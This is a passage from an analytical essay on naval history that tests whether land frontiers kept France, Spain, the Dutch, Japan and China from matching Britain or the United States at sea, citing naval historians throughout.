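Spain stayed neutral until 1762, so in 1760 France faced a British fleet more than twice the size of its own. In 1780 France and Spain together had 27 percent more tonnage than Britain. Britain then attacked the Dutch to put pressure on their trade with the Americans, which added 70,000 tons to the opposing fleets. In 1781 Britain's enemies were almost 50 percent stronger at sea. According to *The Age of the Ship of the Line* (Dull, 2009), the side that could send more ships of the line to sea was successful in all seven Franco-British wars between 1689 and 1815.

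Superior numbers did not give France and Spain command of the sea. In the summer of 1779 they had 121 ships in commission to Britain's 90 and planned a landing in southern England. Chaline's 2012 lecture, *Everywhere in the world. The French Navy and the American War 1778-1783*, explains what went wrong. The Spanish arrived late, the two fleets had little practice in sailing together, and disease crippled the French crews. The allies never took Gibraltar, and Britain beat the main French fleet in the West Indies in 1782. But Britain could no longer blockade the French ports, so French convoys crossed the Atlantic throughout the war. In September 1781, 24 French ships kept 21 British ones out of Chesapeake Bay, and a British army at Yorktown had to surrender.

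French naval spending changed even more than the size of the fleet. By Chaline's figures, it averaged 138 million livres a year in 1778–82 (690 million in total), compared with about 37 million a year during the Seven Years' War (295 million in total). Ships had become more expensive, so the real increase was smaller. In 1778 the army still cost slightly more than the navy, but in 1782 the navy cost 183 million livres and the army 114 million. Chaline considers the American War of Independence the only war in French history in which the navy mattered more than the army, and he attributes that to peace in Europe.

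France borrowed most of what the war cost and did not fund the navy by cutting the army's budget. That budget rose every year and took 43 percent of the total, although few French soldiers were fighting. Peace on land therefore helped the navy mainly by sparing France the cost of a second war.

### What else had changed by 1778

The land war in Germany of 1756–63 cannot explain why the French navy was already weak in 1755. Dull, in *The French Navy and the Seven Years' War*, estimates that at the start of that year it was only about half the size of the British navy. Glete puts France's shipbuilding programme for 1756–60 at no less than two thirds of Britain's, but France lost ships about as fast as it launched them and did not train enough officers and men. More money for ships would have done limited good while the British kept capturing or sinking them.

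Earlier land wars explain more of France's weakness at sea. France launched 25 ships of the line between 1720 and 1728 but only four in the next nine years. Dull writes that it concentrated its money in those years on fighting Austria, which had no navy, but that war began only in 1733, so it cannot account for the whole gap. In 1741 France attacked Austria again, and the new war cost it almost four years of royal income. When Britain openly joined the war in 1744, France had 38 ships of the line, nine of them unfit or nearly so. By the summer of 1745 the navy minister was complaining that his department's credit had run out. After the peace of 1748, France launched 34 ships of the line in six years while Britain launched 15.

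This sequence fits the distraction thesis well, allowing for the years a fleet takes to build. But France chose to attack Austria in 1741, a decision Dull calls probably the worst of Louis XV's miscalculations. The navy was therefore short of money in the 1740s more because of policy than geography.

Spain also made a large difference. In 1778, when it fought without Spain, France had 52 ships in commission against Britain's 66, and its foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, was convinced that it could not win alone. France had also lacked Spain's help for most of the earlier war, partly because Spain's own quarrels on land had ended. Spain settled its long rivalry with Austria in Italy in 1752, and Dull explains that it then had less need of a French alliance.

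Britain, meanwhile, was fighting a land war to hold its thirteen American colonies, and for fear of provoking France it did not put its navy on a war footing until the spring of 1778. Glete thinks that the revolt gave France at least two years' start in shipbuilding, and that this proved decisive in 1781. In *Critical Discussion of the Maritime War of 1778*, a chapter of his 1890 book, Mahan called the fighting in America a powerful diversion in favour of France and Spain. He recalled that the French statesman Turgot had not even wanted the colonists to win, because if Britain reconquered the colonies, it would either have exhausted them or have to garrison them indefinitely. France was using the war in America to divert British strength, as Pitt had used the war in Germany to divert French strength.

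Both countries' circumstances had changed between the two wars, so comparing the wars cannot show how much France gained from peace in Europe. Better evidence comes from 1770, five years before the American revolt, when France and Spain together already had 10 percent more tonnage than Britain. Glete sees the French share as the deliberate choice of a government that had come to care more about trade and colonies than about dominating Italy, Germany or the Low Countries. But Britain was saving money in those years. It usually did most of its building in wartime, on credit and partly in private yards, so a peacetime comparison overstates its rivals' relative strength.

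Historians disagree about whether Britain also suffered from having no ally on the continent. Simms, in *Three Victories and a Defeat*, argues that Britain lost America because it had alienated its European allies. Wilson reports that British ministers drew a similar lesson when the next war came in 1793, but notes that the naval historian Daniel Baugh doubts whether the lack of an ally did much harm. Contemporaries seem to have agreed with Simms. According to Mahan, Britain tried to stir up a war on the continent and the Bourbon governments carefully avoided one. When France's ally Austria went to war with Prussia over Bavaria in 1778, France refused to join in.

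Freedom from land war let France compete with Britain at sea for perhaps twenty years, but French finances could not sustain the effort. France launched about 200,000 tons of warships in the 1780s, again with no war on the continent, and by 1789 the Bourbon fleets were 22 percent larger than Britain's. According to Wilson, the French state could not afford them, and naval spending contributed significantly to the financial crisis of 1788, which led to the Revolution. Britain owed more, about 5.5 billion livres to France's 3.3 billion by Chaline's figures, but it could raise the taxes to pay the interest.

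### Continental powers that led at sea

Spain, the Dutch Republic and France each led Europe at sea for a time while fighting on land. They are exceptions to Mahan's claim about "the inability of a state with even a single continental frontier" to compete at sea with an island, even one with fewer people and resources. Grygiel (2021), in *The Limits of Sea Power*, quotes the remark to show how strongly land borders divert a state from the sea.

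Philip II of Spain (r. 1556–1598) acquired an ocean-going fleet when he took over Portugal in 1580. Portugal had been the leading naval power for much of the century, but it fell to its only neighbour on land, a danger Britain never faced. Philip was already fighting a revolt in the Netherlands, but he could still send about 130 ships against England in 1588. American silver helped him pay for both, though he repeatedly defaulted on his debts.

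The Armada of 1588 failed, but Spain rebuilt its fleet and remained a major naval power for another half-century. In 1639 the Dutch destroyed a huge Spanish fleet at the Downs, off the English coast, in a battle that Koyama and colleagues regard as the end of the Spanish naval threat. By then Spain was fighting France as well as the Dutch, and in 1640 Portugal rebelled. Glete describes Spain as a small naval power from the middle of the seventeenth century. Spain had therefore led, or at least shared the lead, for about sixty years, which is a long time for a state with so many enemies on land. But it never had the mastery that Britain had after 1815, because English and Dutch raiders kept attacking its ports and shipping.

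The Dutch are the hardest case for the distraction thesis, which implies that peace on land should have made them stronger at sea. By the 1640s they had the best navy in Europe, although they were still fighting Spain on land. They made peace in 1648, and within five years they had lost their naval lead to England.

Dull attributes the English success to ships and tactics. The Dutch still relied mainly on merchant ships taken into naval service, while England launched thirteen purpose-built warships of 48 to 56 guns between 1650 and 1654. In March 1653 the English commanders ordered their fleets to fight in a single line. These warships had few guns at the bow and stern, where a cannonball could do the most damage, and in a line the ships ahead and behind protected them. Two months later the English won a crushing victory off the Gabbard shoal in the North Sea.

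A supporter of the thesis could answer that the Dutch led only while their rivals were more distracted. Spain was at war with France from 1635, and England was fighting a civil war for most of the 1640s and expanded its fleet once that war was over. The Dutch could also defend their frontier fairly cheaply, using rivers and land that they could flood. On this account, a state needs only to be less distracted than its rivals. This is a sensible amendment, but it makes the thesis harder to disprove.

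Danger on land did hurt the Dutch later. They built a proper battle fleet and fought England with some success in the 1660s and 1670s, but France overran much of their country in 1672, and for the next forty years they had to pay for large armies against Louis XIV. By Glete's figures, their fleet was no larger in 1780 than in 1720, while Britain's had doubled. This was partly by choice, because the Dutch tried to protect their trade by staying neutral and began to enlarge the fleet again only when that policy failed.

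Louis XIV's France fits the thesis best. In the early 1690s it had the most powerful navy in the world, according to Dull, but Louis was at war with much of Europe. He laid up his fleet and cut shipbuilding to spend his limited money on the army. In the next great war, over the Spanish succession, he put the army first again. When he died in 1715, France had 48 ships of the line, fewer than half as many as twenty years earlier, and many were nearly worn out. Its lead had lasted only a few years. Because Louis already had the ships and gave them up to pay for soldiers, this is clearer evidence than almost anything from the nineteenth century, including the French cuts of 1872.

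The years after Louis's death support the thesis less well. France was at peace with its larger neighbours for most of the next fifteen years and was Britain's ally from 1716, but its navy shrank further, to about 50,000 tons of old ships in 1720. The new government was trying to pay off the previous reign's debts and had little need of a great fleet while Britain was friendly.

Land frontiers seem to have shortened these naval leads more than they prevented them. But three cases cannot prove much, and each has another explanation: Spain's debts, Dutch tactics, and the size of the combined English and Dutch fleets that Louis faced.

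### The United States and Japan

The United States was safe on land, yet for most of the nineteenth century it kept only a small navy. Koyama and colleagues describe a long dispute between the Federalists, who wanted a strong fleet, and followers of Thomas Jefferson, who wanted one only for defence. Even the British blockade of the American coast in the War of 1812 did not settle the dispute. Safety on land gave Americans the means to build a great fleet long before they saw a reason to, as one would expect from Levy and Thompson's argument.

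The United States began serious naval building in the 1880s. By 1897 its fleet was smaller than its European rivals' but could control the approaches to the American coast, and the next year it defeated Spain's. In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battlecruisers, all to be started within three years. The reasons included British interference with American trade during the blockade of Germany and worry about Germany and Japan. The country had little more than 100,000 regular soldiers at the time, so the navy did not have to compete with a large army for money.

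Britain still had more capital ships than the United States when the First World War ended, but it was heavily in debt to the Americans and could not easily afford another naval race. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 it accepted equality with the United States, as Koyama and colleagues recount. The treaty limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. At first Britain kept 22 capital ships and the United States 18, and the totals were to become equal as new ships replaced old ones. Only three of the sixteen ships the United States had approved in 1916 ever served as capital ships. The United States won parity largely by convincing Britain that American finances could support building the rest.

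America's rise as a naval power supports the claim that a country does better at sea when it does not need a large army, but wealth may explain almost all of that rise. The American economy was by then far larger than Britain's, and it could probably have paid for both a large fleet and a large army, as it did in the Second World War.

The quotas for Japan and France are a better test, because Japan's quota was 80 percent larger even though its economy was probably no larger than France's. France stopped work on its newest battleships after war broke out in 1914 because the army needed the workers and guns, while Japan did little fighting on land and kept building. The treaty then preserved the resulting gap. France also had less use for battleships in 1922, with the German fleet gone and Britain friendly, so the army's demands do not explain the whole difference.

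The sea separated Japan from every other great power until its conquests gave it a land frontier, after which it is harder to classify. It fought Russia on the mainland in 1904–05 and annexed Korea in 1910, which gave it a border with Russia. From 1907 its army planned chiefly for war with Russia and its navy for war with the United States, and the two services competed for money. Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, describes how Japan prospered through sea trade and then, in the 1930s, seized a large empire on the Asian mainland, which made it many enemies and overextended it.

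Yet Japan also enlarged its fleet in the 1930s. The treaty limits on its navy lapsed at the end of 1936, it began a full-scale war in China in 1937, and by 1941 it had one of the strongest navies in the world. Because the government was willing to impose hardship on civilians, it could pay for both its army and its navy for several years. Japan would very likely have been stronger against the United States without the war in China, which is consistent with the distraction thesis. But Japan chose that war, so being surrounded by sea did not keep it from taking on the burdens of a continental power.

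### The argument applied to China

China has been both a great sea power and a great land power, though seldom at the same time. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming dynasty had 3,800 vessels, including 400 large warships, according to figures that Koyama and colleagues take from Modelski and Thompson. This made it stronger at sea than Venice or Portugal. The Ming disbanded the fleet after 1419. Historians often connect the decision with the Mongol threat to the north, though cost and court politics also played a part. The later Qing dynasty conquered huge territories in inner Asia but could not defend its coast against Western navies in the nineteenth century. Erickson, Goldstein and Lord (2010) draw this contrast in *China Sets Sail*, where they ask whether China's present naval build-up is a necessity or a diversion.

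McGrath thinks that Britain deliberately kept France's effort divided, and he argues that the United States should do the same to China. In his view, the United States should support the powers on China's borders much as Britain supported the Ottoman Empire as a barrier against Russia. He also suggests that the United States, with its secure borders, doesn't need a massive army any more than Victorian Britain did.

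British ministers generally wanted a calm Europe, so the precedent is weaker than McGrath implies. Grygiel thinks a sea power can gain a good deal from pressure on a rival's land frontier, but it usually has to use subsidies or skilful diplomacy to get the rival's neighbours to apply that pressure. Those neighbours can settle their quarrel with the rival at any time. Britain's greatest fear was an alliance between France and Russia. Grygiel writes that the equivalent for the United States is an alignment between Russia and China instead of friction along their long border.

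In 2009, when it was still unclear whether China would build an ocean-going fleet, Robert Ross predicted in *China's Naval Nationalism* that it would soon start one centred on an aircraft carrier. He thought nationalism, the pursuit of status and the leadership's concern for its own legitimacy were driving China towards such a fleet, as similar motives had driven earlier land powers. He believed a continental power in China's position would do better with sea denial. He expected threats on land, and the large army they required, to limit China's naval power.

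Michael Glosny and Phillip Saunders replied in *Debating China's Naval Nationalism* (2010) that nationalism was an underdeveloped and unconvincing explanation. China has more ordinary reasons to want a fleet. Paine points out that it depends on trade and imports, especially of energy and food, even more than Germany did in the world wars. A government that dependent on trade might want to protect its shipping whatever its people felt about national prestige.

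Ross correctly predicted that China would build aircraft carriers. It commissioned its first in 2012 and its third in 2025, and it now has more warships than any other country, though the American fleet is still larger by tonnage. The limit he predicted on China's navy has been looser than he expected. One reason is that economic growth has allowed China to spend much more on its navy without underfunding its other services. Another is that most of its land borders have become quieter. China settled the last of its border disputes with Russia in 2008 and has reached agreements with most of its other neighbours. In 2015 it announced a cut of 300,000 troops, most of them from the army.

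China's economy grew as its land frontiers became quieter, so we cannot tell from budgets alone how much each has helped its fleet. China still has territorial disputes with India and Bhutan, and Chinese and Indian soldiers killed one another in the Himalayas in 2020. But high mountains make a large invasion from India difficult, and China has nuclear weapons, so it has less need than France had after 1871 to match the size of a neighbour's army.

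Paine doubts the value of China's fleet for a different reason, its vulnerable access to the ocean. China has 13 neighbours by land and seven by sea, and the waters off its coast are narrow, shallow and full of islands. In wartime its neighbours could use submarines, shore artillery, aircraft and drones to close those waters to Chinese ships, as Ukraine has done to Russian ships in the Black Sea. She compares China with Germany, which built large navies that it could not reliably use in either world war. Her argument would hold even if China had no army to pay for.

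The comparison between China and Germany fits a long war over trade better than a short war near China's coast. Germany had to get past Britain to reach anything worth fighting for at sea. China can pursue several of its main aims, including control of Taiwan, in or beside its own coastal waters, where nearby bases and land-based missiles can support its ships. Its fleet might be very dangerous there even if it could not protect tankers in the Indian Ocean.

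China's border with Russia, which is more than 4,000 kilometres long, could affect China's naval budget more than any other frontier. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over it in 1969, and for most of the next two decades China kept large forces in the north and a navy fit mainly for coastal defence. China was also much poorer then. If relations with Russia broke down again now, China would have far more money to meet the same danger, and its leaders would have to decide how much of the fleet, if any, to give up for the army.
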